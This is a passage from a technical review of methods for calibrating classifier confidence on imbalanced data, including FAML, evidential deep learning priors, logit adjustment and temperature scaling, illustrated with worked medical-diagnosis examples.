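Xia and colleagues conclude that their method gives fair uncertainty estimates for all classes, but their medical results don't include uncertainty or calibration figures for individual classes. A hospital could not tell from these results whether the method now marks misdiagnosed dermatofibromas as uncertain.

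### FAML's adaptive prior

Chen and colleagues designed FAML for data with several views. It keeps the class weighting from Hybrid-EDL but changes the prior, the loss and how it combines the views.

FAML bases the prior on how well the network is learning each class:

β_k = γ × N_k / (number of training cases in class k that the network classifies correctly)

The constant γ sets the overall strength of the prior. For example, if γ is 1 and the network correctly classifies 980 of 1,000 common cases and 5 of 20 rare ones, the prior is 1,000/980, or about 1.02, for the common class and 20/5, or 4, for the rare class. The table compares this prior with the uniform one.

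| Evidence for common class, rare class | Prediction with uniform prior | Prediction with FAML's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% each | Rare, 80% |
| 0, 3 | Rare, 80% | Rare, 87% |
| 2, 0 | Common, 75% | Rare, 57% |
| 27, 0 | Common, 97% | Common, 88% |

The classifier now assigns an input with no evidence to the rare class with 80% confidence, even though only 2% of the training cases belong to that class. The prior raises confidence in correct rare-class predictions and reverses weakly supported predictions of the common class. It does little about confident errors, however. If the input in the last row belongs to the rare class, the classifier still misclassifies it with 88% confidence.

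Unlike the prior in class-balanced EDL, Chen and colleagues' prior gives no extra help to a small class that is easy to learn. They first adjust it after 20 passes over the training data and then update it every five passes. The delay is probably necessary because the formula would divide by zero if the network recognised no rare cases, and Mustapha and colleagues found that this often happened early in training.

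A more serious weakness is that the prior depends on training accuracy. With γ at 1, the prior returns to 1 for every class once the network classifies all the training cases correctly, which Chen and colleagues present as a desirable link to standard EDL. Mustapha and colleagues' networks eventually fitted nearly all the rare training examples but still missed many new ones. In that situation, FAML's prior would give the rare class no extra support. Measuring accuracy on held-out cases would avoid this, if the rare class had enough of them.

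Chen and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.1 to 10 and got the best accuracy between 1 and 10. They infer that amplifying the differences between classes helps. A larger γ multiplies every starting amount by the same factor, which widens the absolute differences but leaves the ratios unchanged. The network must also output more evidence to overcome the prior.

### The penalty for uneven evidence

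FAML's "fairness degree" is the variance of the average evidence per class:

FD = (1/K) Σ_k (ē_k − ē)²

Here ē_k is the average evidence for class k, and ē is the mean of these averages. A lower value of the expression counts as fairer. Chen and colleagues add the expression to the loss, with a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training.

Suppose the average evidence is 40 for a common class and 10 for a rare one. The mean is 25 and the variance is 225. The network can bring the variance to zero by raising the rare class to 40, lowering the common class to 10, or outputting no evidence for any class. The main loss discourages the last option, since it is high when the true class has no evidence. Weaker evidence still lowers the variance penalty, though, and halving all the evidence cuts it by three quarters. The penalty can therefore even out confidence by making the network less certain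 about common classes, without teaching it anything about rare ones.

It is also unclear which average the penalty uses. The stated aim is that cases of every class should receive, on average, the same evidence for their true class, but the definition refers to the average evidence for each class across all samples. A network that gives every case 10 units of evidence for its true class and none for the others meets the stated aim. With 1,000 common cases and 20 rare ones, however, its average evidence across all cases is 9.8 for the common class and 0.2 for the rare class, and the variance of these averages is 23. If FAML uses this average, the penalty would push even this network to assign evidence for the rare class to common cases.

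### Aligning and combining data views

FAML also penalises disagreement between views during training. For each class, it computes the variance of the class's probability under each view's Dirichlet distribution. This variance is p(1 − p)/(S + 1), where p is the class's average probability and S is the total of evidence and prior. FAML then adds up the differences between the two views' variances over all classes.

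This measure responds mainly to differences in certainty. Take the three tumour classes Her2, Normal and Basal with the uniform prior.

| First view's evidence | Second view's evidence | Measured disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 for Normal | 27 for Basal | 0.002 |
| 27 for Normal | None | 0.163 |

Two confident views that contradict each other incur a penalty about 80 times smaller than a confident view paired with one that has no evidence. With only two classes, complete contradiction would incur no penalty, because p(1 − p) is the same for probabilities of 97% and 3%. Chen and colleagues accurately describe the measure as agreement in uncertainty estimation. But they reported that in Her2 tumours one view favoured Normal and the other Basal, and this penalty hardly discourages that problem.

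FAML then averages the views' evidence, weighting each view by 1 minus its uncertainty mass. In the earlier Her2 tumour example, 27 units of evidence for Normal in one view outweighed 3 units for Her2 in the other, and the prediction was Normal with 86% confidence.

FAML's prior helps only a little here. Suppose Her2 starts with 4 and the other two classes with 1 each.

1. The prior adds up to 6. In the first view the total is 33, so the uncertainty mass is 6/33, or 0.18. In the second it is 6/9, or 0.67.
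2. The weights are therefore 0.82 and 0.33, which are 71% and 29% of their sum.
3. The combined evidence is 0.71 × 27 = 19.2 for Normal and 0.29 × 3 = 0.9 for Her2.
4. After adding the prior, the amounts are 4.9 for Her2, 20.2 for Normal and 1 for Basal. The answer is still Normal, with 77% confidence.

Her2's starting amount would have to be about 23 to change the answer. With γ at 1, that would happen only if the network classified about one in 23 of its Her2 training cases correctly.

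In this calculation, the uncertainty mass is the prior's share of the total, S. Chen and colleagues also write it as K/S, which is the same only when the prior adds up to K. For the two-class input with no evidence, the prior's share is 1 but K/S is 0.40, so the choice of formula affects whether a hospital would refer such a case.

### What FAML improves

Chen and colleagues tested FAML on non-medical datasets of handwritten digits, animals, scenes, faces and everyday objects. They held out a fifth of each dataset as a balanced test set and sampled the rest to create a strong imbalance. The table compares FAML with TMC, the earlier method for combining views, on the most common third and the rarest third of the classes. ECE is in percentage points.

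| Dataset | Method | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare | ECE, common | ECE, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten (digits) | TMC | 99.2% | 69.3% | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| Handwritten (digits) | FAML | 98.3% | 92.5% | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| Animal | TMC | 89.6% | 42.7% | 37.4 | 20.1 |
| Animal | FAML | 91.6% | 58.4% | 14.1 | 17.6 |
| Scene15 | TMC | 70.0% | 25.4% | 32.1 | 16.8 |
| Scene15 | FAML | 75.2% | 46.3% | 16.7 | 15.5 |
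| YaleB (faces) | TMC | 99.1% | 35.7% | 45.8 | 38.6 |
| YaleB (faces) | FAML | 99.1% | 87.4% | 36.9 | 33.2 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | TMC | 95.2% | 53.6% | 25.8 | 31.9 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | FAML | 99.5% | 72.8% | 23.8 | 27.8 |

Accuracy on the rarest third of classes rose by 16 to 52 points, but calibration there improved by only 1 to 5 points. On four of the five datasets, calibration improved more on the common classes than on the rare ones.

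FAML had the lowest calibration error in 13 of the 15 combinations of dataset and class group, though Chen and colleagues write that it consistently has the lowest. The exceptions were the middle third of Scene15, where TMC and another baseline were better calibrated, and the common faces, where two baselines were. On the rarest third of classes, FAML led the best baseline by 1.1 to 1.3 points on three datasets, which is about the same as the variation between runs or less.

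Most of the calibration error on common digits came from underconfidence. TMC classified 99.2% of them correctly, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.8 of its 31.6 points of error, and its average confidence must have been just under 70%. FAML was less underconfident on these digits, with about 75% confidence and 98.3% accuracy. On common faces, it had about 63% confidence and 99.1% accuracy. Even on the rarest third of the faces, FAML misclassified only 12.6% of cases, so at least 20 of its 33 points of error came from underconfidence.

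Underconfidence of this kind is often easy to correct after training. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all of a network's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) recommends reporting results with and without this correction when comparing EDL with ordinary networks. Reporting FAML's results both ways would help show whether its lower ECE comes from learning better evidence or simply from outputting more of it.

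The ECE also depends on how confidence is defined. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) uses 1 minus the uncertainty mass for its evidential baselines in the main experiments and reports results for the highest class probability separately. A case with 13 units of evidence for nevus, 13 for melanoma and 1 for dermatofibroma has 90% confidence by the first definition and 47% by the second. Chen and colleagues describe ECE as a comparison of predicted probabilities with accuracy, which suggests that they use the second definition.

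Some of the ECE figures are inconsistent. On the digits, TMC's error was 31.6 points on the common classes, 23.1 on the middle ones and 23.4 on the rare ones. These groups have three, three and four classes, so the weighted average is 25.8. If all the calculations use the same confidence bins, the error over all classes cannot exceed this average, because combining groups can cancel errors but never add to them. Chen and colleagues report 28.9. Three other baselines on the digits and one on the faces have the same problem. The broad pattern of underconfidence is too large for these discrepancies to explain, but differences of a few points between methods are not reliable.

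The ablation, on Caltech101, covers only accuracy.

| Parts of FAML in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 73.8% |
| Adaptive prior | 79.1% |
| Adaptive prior and view alignment | 80.0% |
| Adaptive prior and fairness penalty | 84.3% |
| All three | 87.1% |

The fairness penalty adds 5 to 7 points to a network that already has the adaptive prior. Chen and colleagues did not test the penalty by itself. They also did not test the effect of removing class weighting, which produced most of the improvement in Xia and colleagues' ablation. The table therefore shows that the penalty helps classification, but not that it improves confidence.

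Chen and colleagues' plots show that FAML spreads evidence more evenly across the digit classes than TMC, and that its uncertainty on the animals is lower and more uniform. But FAML still got 42% of the rarest animals wrong, compared with 8% of the most common ones, so it is debatable whether the two groups should have similar uncertainty. The results also don't show how many rare cases FAML misclassified with high confidence or how many it classified correctly with low confidence, and the ECE for a class group combines both errors.

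### Later evidential methods for imbalanced data

More recent work has set the prior in other ways, used uncertainty to choose what the network learns from, and combined several networks. Most of this work reports better accuracy on rare classes but often includes little about calibration.

*Bi-level Meta-Policy Control for Dynamic Uncertainty Calibration in Evidential Deep Learning* (Yang, Ma and Chen, 2025) provides the clearest case of accuracy and calibration moving in opposite directions. In its method, a second network chooses each class's prior and the strength of the penalty term during training. This network's reward rises with accuracy and falls when calibration error increases or when uncertainty becomes worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Yang, Ma and Chen tested the method on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in the largest class and 50 in the smallest.

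| Measure | Plain EDL | Learned prior and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, second-rarest class | 9.1% | 47.3% |
| Accuracy, rarest class | 0.9% | 36.5% |
| ECE | 8.8 points | 49.4 points |
| Error in separating right from wrong predictions | 36.2% | 28.5% |

The text describes this as an improvement across all metrics, but the ECE became more than five times as large. Although the uncertainty score ranked predictions better, the network's confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. A hospital might benefit from using this network to refer the most uncertain tenth of cases, but it would be badly misled if it read the network's confidence as a probability.

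Underconfidence is again the likely cause. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs to which Yang and colleagues added no imbalance, the method was 91.3% accurate but had an ECE of 40.9 points. Giving calibration ten times as much weight in the reward cut the ECE to 12.4 points with almost no change in accuracy. They report this adjustment only for datasets without added imbalance. Their method also raised accuracy on ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10 by 12 points, so the gains on rare classes may come partly from better training in general.

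Ding, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hardness from Noise*, treat a high uncertainty mass for an aerial or satellite image as a sign that the network was trained on too few similar examples. They multiply each image's loss by (2K/S)³, so an image with an uncertainty mass of 0.75 gets a weight of 3.4 and one with a mass of 0.10 gets 0.008. They also soften the labels of images they judge ambiguous, so that the network doesn't fit noise.

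This weighting suits rare cases with little evidence but could make confident errors worse. If an image shows a rare type of ship but the network has strong evidence for a common type, the uncertainty mass is low and the image hardly counts in training. Ding and colleagues nevertheless report that, on a collection of 23 types of ship, average accuracy across classes rose from 68.2% for an ordinary network to 81.4%. They report no calibration measure, so the effect on confident errors is unknown.

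Another approach is to create synthetic examples of the rare classes. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Multi-view Learning for Long-tailed Classification*, blend each chosen rare example with others of its class that have similar evidence, giving more weight to those with low uncertainty. They do this until the classes are equal in size, then retrain. On their version of the animal data, accuracy rose from 24.3% without the synthetic examples to 31.4% with them. Random blending weights gave 30.8%, so most of the gain came from having more examples. On five of their six datasets, the uncertainty-based weights added less than one point over random weights. On the sixth, PIE, which has only ten images per class, they added 13 points.

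Tang and colleagues also describe a way of combining views that favours the group's consensus. They add the views one at a time, and when they add the Vth view, they give it a weight of 1/V and the evidence combined so far a weight of (V − 1)/V. This works out to the plain average of all the views' evidence, so a view with 27 units for the wrong class still outweighs one with 3 units for the right class.

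*Mastering the Minority* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains several small expert networks in sequence for text classification, so that later ones concentrate on the cases earlier ones got wrong. It then gives the most weight to the expert that is most confident about a case. This works if the expert that specializes in rare categories is also the most confident about them. However, an earlier expert that is confidently wrong can outweigh it, which is the same weakness as in FAML's combination of views.

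Some recent methods do not adjust for class size. Yoon and Kim replace the fixed prior with one that the network predicts for each input, using a distribution that can represent several competing answers. They report better uncertainty estimates than earlier methods on data that include imbalanced classes. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) replaces EDL's loss with one derived from possibility theory, which describes what the data cannot rule out instead of dividing a fixed total probability between the answers. The new loss has no term for class size, yet the paper reports results that match or beat comparable methods on tests that include imbalanced data. If these results hold up, standard EDL's loss and distribution may cause some of the trouble with rare classes, in addition to imbalance.

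Methods differ on which classes should get the larger prior. *Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an evidential network that labels each pixel of a medical scan and sets each class's prior in proportion to its share of the pixels in the training labels. For a pixel with no evidence, the predicted probabilities therefore match the class frequencies in the training data. Class-balanced EDL gives rarer classes larger priors, so the rarest class gets the highest probability when there is no evidence.

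## The argument that confidence follows class frequencies and can be corrected for them

Other researchers don't consider low confidence on a rare class a flaw, provided it matches how rare the class is. In their view, a probability always refers to a population. A classifier learns probabilities for the class frequencies in its training data, and anyone who uses it on patients with different class frequencies has to recalculate those probabilities. They can do this with Bayes' rule, without retraining the classifier.

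### Both errors in a perfectly calibrated classifier

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases, 100 of which belong to a rare class. Each case shows one of two signs, and that sign is the classifier's only input.

| Sign | Rare cases | Common cases | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | Rare | 60% |
| B | 40 | 9,860 | Common | 99.6% |

This classifier is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero. It correctly classifies about 60% of the cases with sign A and 99.6% of those with sign B. Its overall accuracy is 99.2%, the highest possible using these two signs.

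The classifier still makes both errors. It recognises 60 rare cases with only 60% confidence, and it assigns the other 40 to the common class with 99.6% confidence. If doctors review every case below 80% confidence, they will see the 100 patients with sign A and none of the 40 whose rare disease the classifier missed. Yet both confidences are correct for this hospital.

The example proves that both errors can occur without any fault in learning, but when a real network makes them, its learning may still be at fault.

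### Recalculating for a different class mix

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class k for a case that looks like x:

P(k | x) = P(x | k) × πₖ / P(x)

Here πₖ is the share of class k in the training population, and P(x | k) is how often cases of class k look like x. Dividing P(k | x) by πₖ leaves P(x | k) / P(x), which depends on class frequencies only through P(x), and P(x) is the same for every class. Scaling the results to sum to 1 removes P(x) and gives the probabilities for a population in which all classes are equally common. For a population with other class frequencies π′ₖ, one multiplies each P(k | x) by π′ₖ / πₖ before scaling.

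For sign A, the calculation for an equal mix runs as follows.

1. The classifier gives the rare class 60% and the common class 40%. Their shares of the training data are 1% and 99%.
2. Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.01 = 60 for the rare class and 0.40 / 0.99 = 0.404 for the common class.
3. The sum is 60.404, so the rare class now has a probability of 60 / 60.404, or 99.3%.

For sign B, the divided values are 0.404 for the rare class and 1.006 for the common class, so the probability of the common class falls from 99.6% to 71.3%. The next table adds a population in which one case in ten belongs to the rare class, as might be true at a specialist clinic.

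| Rare cases in the population | Sign A: probability of rare | Sign B: probability of common |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.0% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 71.3% |

The predictions are the same in every row, and only the confidence changes. The classifier still misses 40% of the rare cases, because no recalculation can add information that the signs lack. The confidence figures in each row are correct for one population. If the original hospital used the figures for an equal mix and reviewed every case with confidence below 80%, its doctors would have to examine all 9,900 patients with sign B to find 40 rare cases.

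The correction can be large for skin images. Suppose a classifier trained on all of HAM10000 rates a lesion as equally likely to be a nevus or a melanoma. After correcting for the shares of the two classes in each source, the probability of melanoma is about 4% if the image came from the Viennese monitoring system and about 72% if it came from the Queensland practice. This assumes that melanomas look the same in both places, which may not be true if monitoring catches them earlier.

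### Logit adjustment

The best-known version of this correction for neural networks comes from Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. "Long-tailed" describes data with a few common classes and many rare ones, and a logit is a network's raw score for a class. Since softmax takes the exponential of each score, dividing a probability by πₖ amounts to subtracting log πₖ from the score. The method therefore predicts the class with the highest value of

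zₖ − τ × log πₖ

where τ sets the strength of the adjustment. With τ at 0 nothing changes, and with τ at 1 the formula is the Bayes correction for an equal mix.

The image with scores of 4 for nevus, 2 for melanoma and 1 for dermatofibroma has softmax probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. With HAM10000's class frequencies and τ at 1, the adjusted scores are 4.4, 4.2 and 5.5. The probabilities become 21%, 17% and 62%, so the prediction changes from nevus to dermatofibroma. With only two classes, the adjusted classifier predicts the rare class whenever that class's original probability exceeds its share of the training data, which is 1% in the 10,000-case example.

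Menon and colleagues prove that this rule minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the individual classes. In the 10,000-case example, the error rate is 40% on the rare class and 0.4% on the common one, so the balanced error is 20.2%. Choosing the class with the largest P(x | k) gives the lowest possible balanced error, and subtracting log πₖ from the logarithm of the true probability leads to the same choice. The proof doesn't cover confidence or any measure of error other than the balanced error. If the original 4% for dermatofibroma was correct, a hospital with HAM10000's class frequencies would mislabel 96% of lesions like this one by using the rule, which labels them dermatofibroma.

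Menon and colleagues point out that the idea predates deep learning researchers' interest in it. Statisticians already used it for samples that over-represent some groups by design. Developers can also build the adjustment into training by adding τ × log πₖ to each score inside the loss. They then predict from the unadjusted scores. When τ = 1, this loss is also called Balanced Softmax.

In theory, weighting every class equally in the cross-entropy loss leads to the same equal-mix probabilities. Xia and colleagues' class-averaged loss applies that weighting to EDL. Menon and colleagues argue that weighting has little effect in practice if the network can fit every training example, because a loss of zero stays zero under any weights. Their loss instead widens the gap required between a rare class's score and a common one's. With 99 common cases for every rare one, the extra gap is log 99,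 or about 4.6.

The correction improves accuracy when the class mix of the new data is known. In *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022) used CIFAR-100-LT, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 100 times as many training images in the largest class as in the smallest. They started with a classifier already adjusted for equally common classes and tested it on data where the largest class was 50 times the size of the smallest. Adjusting the classifier to the actual mix raised accuracy from 65.1% to 70.3% when the same classes were common as in training, and from 36.1% to 46.1% when the classes that had been rare in training were the common ones.

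### Overconfidence before the correction

The correction is accurate only if the original probabilities are accurate. Suppose an overconfident network gives cases with sign B a 99.99% probability of belonging to the common class, instead of 99.6%. In the original hospital, the difference of 0.4 points hardly matters. But dividing by a class frequency of 1% magnifies errors in small probabilities. After correction to an equal mix, the network's confidence is 99.0%, when it should be 71.3%.

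Sanchez Aimar and colleagues state explicitly that the network must be calibrated for the class mix it was trained on, and they found that ordinary training does not achieve this. Their method combines three classifiers, one adjusted to the training mix, one to equally common classes and one to a reversed mix in which the rare classes become common. Averaging the scores makes the adjustments cancel out, so the combination targets equally common classes. The table gives their results on a test set with equally common classes, with ECE in percentage points.

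| Method on CIFAR-100-LT | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 38.8% | 32.0 |
| Ordinary network, with mixup | 40.8% | 9.6 |
| Three adjusted classifiers | 49.2% | 17.6 |
| Three adjusted classifiers, with mixup | 52.0% | 4.9 |

The adjusted classifiers target the same class mix as the test set, so a difference in class frequencies cannot explain their remaining error of 17.6 points. Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion, removes most of that error. A network trained on blends has less opportunity to become certain about individual training images.

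Researchers disagree about whether mixup should favour rare classes. Xu, Chai and Yuan (2021), in *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective*, prove that ordinary mixup leaves the class frequencies unchanged, so most blends come from common classes. They consider this a defect, and their version draws one image of each pair mainly from rare classes and gives the rarer class more weight in the blend. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues consider the unchanged frequencies an advantage, because the correction uses the training frequencies and becomes inaccurate if blending changes them. Their comparison favours ordinary mixup. The version that favours rare classes, combined with a frequency-adjusted loss, had an ECE of 23.0 points on CIFAR-100-LT, hardly better than the 24.3 points of the adjusted loss alone. But those two figures come from Xu and colleagues'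 single networks, so the methods differ in more than their use of mixup.

A simpler test of calibration is to average a network's probabilities for each class. If the network is calibrated, each average equals the class's share of the cases. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, made this comparison on the training images. On ImageNet-LT, which has between 5 and 1,280 photographs in each of 1,000 classes, ordinary networks gave the rarest classes about 13% less probability than their share. On CIFAR-100-LT, the shortfall was 72%. These networks therefore underestimated rare classes even relative to their training frequencies, so dividing the probabilities by those frequencies corrects too little.

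This helps explain why the theoretical strength, τ = 1, is often not the best in practice. Zhu and colleagues built the adjustment into training and found that other strengths gave higher average recall (the share of a class's cases that the classifier recognises) on most of their datasets. On Places-LT, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene, they chose 1.3. As the strength rose from 1.1 to 1.6, recall on the rarest classes rose from 20.4% to 29.4% and recall on the most common ones fell from 35.5% to 31.2%. The average over all classes stayed between 29.6% and 30.7%, so the choice of strength mostly affects how errors are distributed among the classes.

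A strength above 1 also makes the confidence hard to interpret. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues show that if the network were calibrated, a strength of τ would give probabilities for a population with class frequencies proportional to πₖ^(1−τ). With 99 common cases for every rare one and τ at 1.3, rare cases would outnumber common ones in that population by four to one. The extra strength may be compensating for the network's bias, but better recall cannot confirm this. Menon and colleagues suggest choosing τ by its effect on calibration in held-out data, which at least tests the calibration that a hospital needs.

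### Rare cases that look different after training

The correction replaces one set of class frequencies with another and leaves P(x | k) unchanged. It therefore assumes that the network responds to new cases of a class as it does to the training cases of that class. This assumption can fail even when both come from the same hospital, because a large network can memorise five photographs by incidental details, such as a shadow or a ruler, that new photographs don't share.

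Suppose a network memorised the 40 rare training cases with sign B in this way, by their incidental details. All the other training cases with sign B are common, so the network would give new cases with sign B a near-zero probability of being rare. The correction multiplies that probability by about 100, which makes little difference if it starts at one in a million. The 40% of rare patients who have sign B would still get a confident wrong diagnosis.

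Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, found a shift of this kind when they used the logit-adjusted loss to further train CLIP, a large network pre-trained on images and text. On ImageNet-LT, retraining all its weights raised accuracy on the common classes but lowered it on the rare ones, and overall accuracy was 72.9%, compared with 73.5% when they trained only a new final layer. On Places-LT, the overall accuracies were 46.4% and 48.5%.

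To find the cause, they compared how widely each class's features were spread in training and test images. Features are the numbers the network computes from an image before the final layer. After full retraining, the two distributions no longer matched for the rare classes. Adjusting only about 0.1% to 2% of the weights kept them consistent and gave better results. Here the problem comes from what the network learned, as advocates of evidential methods would expect, and knowing the class frequencies does not fix it.

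Comparing recall on training and test data can help distinguish this fault from the harmless errors in the 10,000-case example. In that example, the classifier recognises 60% of rare cases in the training data and would recognise about 60% of new ones. But in an ordinary network trained on ImageNet-LT, Zhu and colleagues found that recall on the rarest classes was nearly half as high on test images as on training images, while recall on the common classes was high on both. They conclude that the problem does not depend on the class mix of the test data. The drop in recall supports this, since a class's recall doesn't depend on how many cases of other classes are in the test data.

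*Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on any fixed adjustment per class, including one learned from data. The paper illustrates this limit with a classifier trained on many more examples of cats than of leopards.

| Image | Probability of cat | Probability of leopard |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a leopard | 56% | 44% |
| Distant, partly hidden leopard | 70% | 30% |
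| Cat | 67% | 33% |

To correct the second prediction, the adjustment must raise the leopard's score relative to the cat's by more than log(70/30), or 0.85. To keep the third prediction right, it must raise it by less than log(67/33), or 0.71. No fixed adjustment can do both. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right for the training mix, the Bayes correction would give the best possible ranking for an equal mix, so this conflict indicates that the probabilities are wrong.

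In practice, the fixed adjustment often achieves most of the possible improvement. Wang and colleagues tested it on a model that diagnoses 508 genetic disorders from facial photographs and text, counting only patients whose true diagnosis was among the model's first ten suggestions. Logit adjustment raised the share with the right diagnosis in first place from 64.0% to 70.6%. Their own method, which also considers how closely the suggested diseases compete in each case, reached 72.3%. For the rarer 80% of disorders, logit adjustment raised the share from 62.9% to 78.8%, and their method reached 79.6%.

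The gap was much larger on a dataset unlike the model's training data, with 62.5% for logit adjustment and 85.6% for their method, but this test had only 32 eligible patients. On Places-LT, logit adjustment lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 44.5%. All these results concern the order of the suggestions, so they don't show whether the adjusted confidence was right.

### Unknown class frequencies

The formula needs two sets of class frequencies, and users may know neither. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) discusses the problem for large pre-trained networks, whose original training data are usually unavailable. It describes one method that estimates the missing frequencies and then combines the original network's scores with those of a version trained further on the task.

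Class frequencies may also change while the classifier is in use, for example during an epidemic. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) distinguishes this problem from poor calibration. Calibration methods improve the probabilities for one population but do not adapt them to another, and standard logit adjustment assumes that the new frequencies are known. A hospital that relies on the correction therefore has to keep monitoring how common each disease is among its patients.

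### Calibration methods for long-tailed image recognition

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tried to correct the confidence of image classifiers more directly. They trained on long-tailed data but usually measured ECE on test sets in which every class was equally common, so part of the error they found may come from the change in class frequencies between training and testing. For example, the classifier in the 10,000-case example has an ECE of zero at its own hospital but 32 percentage points on a test set with equally common classes.

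In *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021) argued that networks become most overconfident about common classes because these have more training examples to push their scores up. Their remedy, label-aware smoothing, lowers the target for the true class y from 1 to 1 − ε_y and divides ε_y equally among the other K − 1 classes. Common classes get a larger ε_y than rare ones. If ε_y is 20% for the most common class and 2% for the rarest, the loss is lowest at 80% confidence on training examples of the most common class and at 98% on those of the rarest.

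They train in two stages. The first trains the whole network on the original data, and the second applies this smoothing while adjusting the final layer on samples balanced across classes. On ImageNet-LT, one version of two-stage training without smoothing or mixup reduced ECE from 13.7 to 4.9 points, and adding mixup to the first stage reduced it to 2.2, so much of the improvement came before label-aware smoothing. They attribute high confidence on common classes to larger weights in the final layer, but Menon and colleagues found that pattern with one standard optimiser and not with another, Adam, so this part of the explanation depends on how the network is trained.

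Class-dependent temperature scaling works on a network that has already been trained. Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, divide the score of each class k by its own temperature:

Tₖ = T + 0.1 × (size of class k / size of the largest class)

Here T is the single temperature that ordinary temperature scaling would use. Common classes get a higher temperature, which is meant to lower their confidence. On CIFAR-100-LT, T was 2.01, and the class temperatures ranged only from 2.02 to 2.11. ECE fell from 32.8 points to 3.7 with the single temperature and to 2.8 with the class temperatures, so nearly all of the gain came from the single temperature.

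With this formula, a higher temperature lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. For example, a score of −4 becomes −1.98 at a temperature of 2.02 and −1.89 at 2.11. The sign of a score therefore determines whether the method helps or harms a common class, even though the sign has no meaning of its own, since softmax depends only on differences between scores. Menon and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that rescale a network's weights by class. Subtracting log πₖ avoids the problem because the adjustment doesn't depend on the score.

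*Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail* (Chen and Su, 2023) addresses the lack of rare examples for choosing a temperature by using information from common classes.

1. It summarises the features of each class in the training set by a mean and a spread, treating them as a normal distribution.
2. For each rare class, it measures how similar this distribution is to that of every common class.
3. It moves the rare class's mean and spread slightly towards those of the common classes, with more influence for similar ones. In most experiments, 99.8% of the result still comes from the rare class itself.
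4. It gives each rare held-out example a weight between 0.3 and 5, according to how much more likely the example is under the new distribution than under the old one. Common examples get a weight of 1.
5. It chooses a single temperature that minimises the weighted loss.

On a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 100 to 1, ECE was 21.8 points before calibration, 12.2 with ordinary temperature scaling and 9.8 with the transfer method. On ImageNet-LT, the figures were 10.2, 6.7 and 3.5.

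These are real gains, but the reasoning conflicts with the Bayes correction. Chen and Su assume that the probability of a class, given the features, is the same in the long-tailed data and in the balanced test. In the 10,000-case example, however, the probability of the rare class given sign A is 60% in the imbalanced population and 99.3% in the balanced one. A single temperature also cannot correct the confidence for both signs. Dividing the scores by 6 would lower confidence on sign B from 99.6% to 71.3%, the correct value for an equal mix, but it would also lower confidence on sign A from 60% to 52%, when it should rise to 99.3%.

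*Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) tested temperatures learned freely for each class. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 100 to 1, they reduced ECE to 2.1 points, compared with 7.5 for a single temperature. On CIFAR-100 with the same imbalance, they gave 4.0 points, slightly worse than the 3.7 for a single temperature. A likely reason is that the smallest class has only 5 training images in CIFAR-100, compared with 50 in CIFAR-10. To address this, the paper combines each class's temperature with one learned from all cases of similar confidence, which lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 to 2.6 points.

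This method also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.8% to 70.3%. Unlike a single temperature, separate class temperatures can change predictions, so they may have partly compensated for class frequencies, much like logit adjustment.

More recently, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) also found that miscalibration grew substantially on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100, where common-class predictions dominate the confidence levels that contain most cases. A low ECE can hide lower accuracy. For example, a rival method, FeatClip, had the lowest ECE in four of the long-tailed comparisons, but its accuracy was sometimes 4% to 6% lower than that of the paper's own method.

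Recent work also borrows from common classes to correct features rather than confidence. *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency* (2025) takes features from large pre-trained networks such as CLIP, generates more for the rare classes to approximate the distribution of a full sample, and trains a classifier on the enlarged set. "Calibrating" in the title refers to correcting the features, not to matching confidence to accuracy.

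*Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) gives an extreme example of a misleadingly low ECE. It trained classifiers on synthetic data with ten classes and a 30-to-1 imbalance, then tested them on balanced data. With ordinary cross-entropy and several newer losses, the average accuracy per class was only about 16%, compared with 10% for guessing. The ECE was still small because the classifiers gave nearly every class a probability close to 10%, which roughly matched how often they were right. Logit adjustment, Balanced Softmax and class-weighted cross-entropy all achieved higher accuracy per class.

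## The argument that the training data should be left as they are

Some clinical statisticians advise against changing the class frequencies of the training data. They don't regard imbalance as a fault, because a patient's estimated risk should reflect how common the disease is among similar patients. If a model misses too many rare cases, they would lower the threshold for acting on its estimates.

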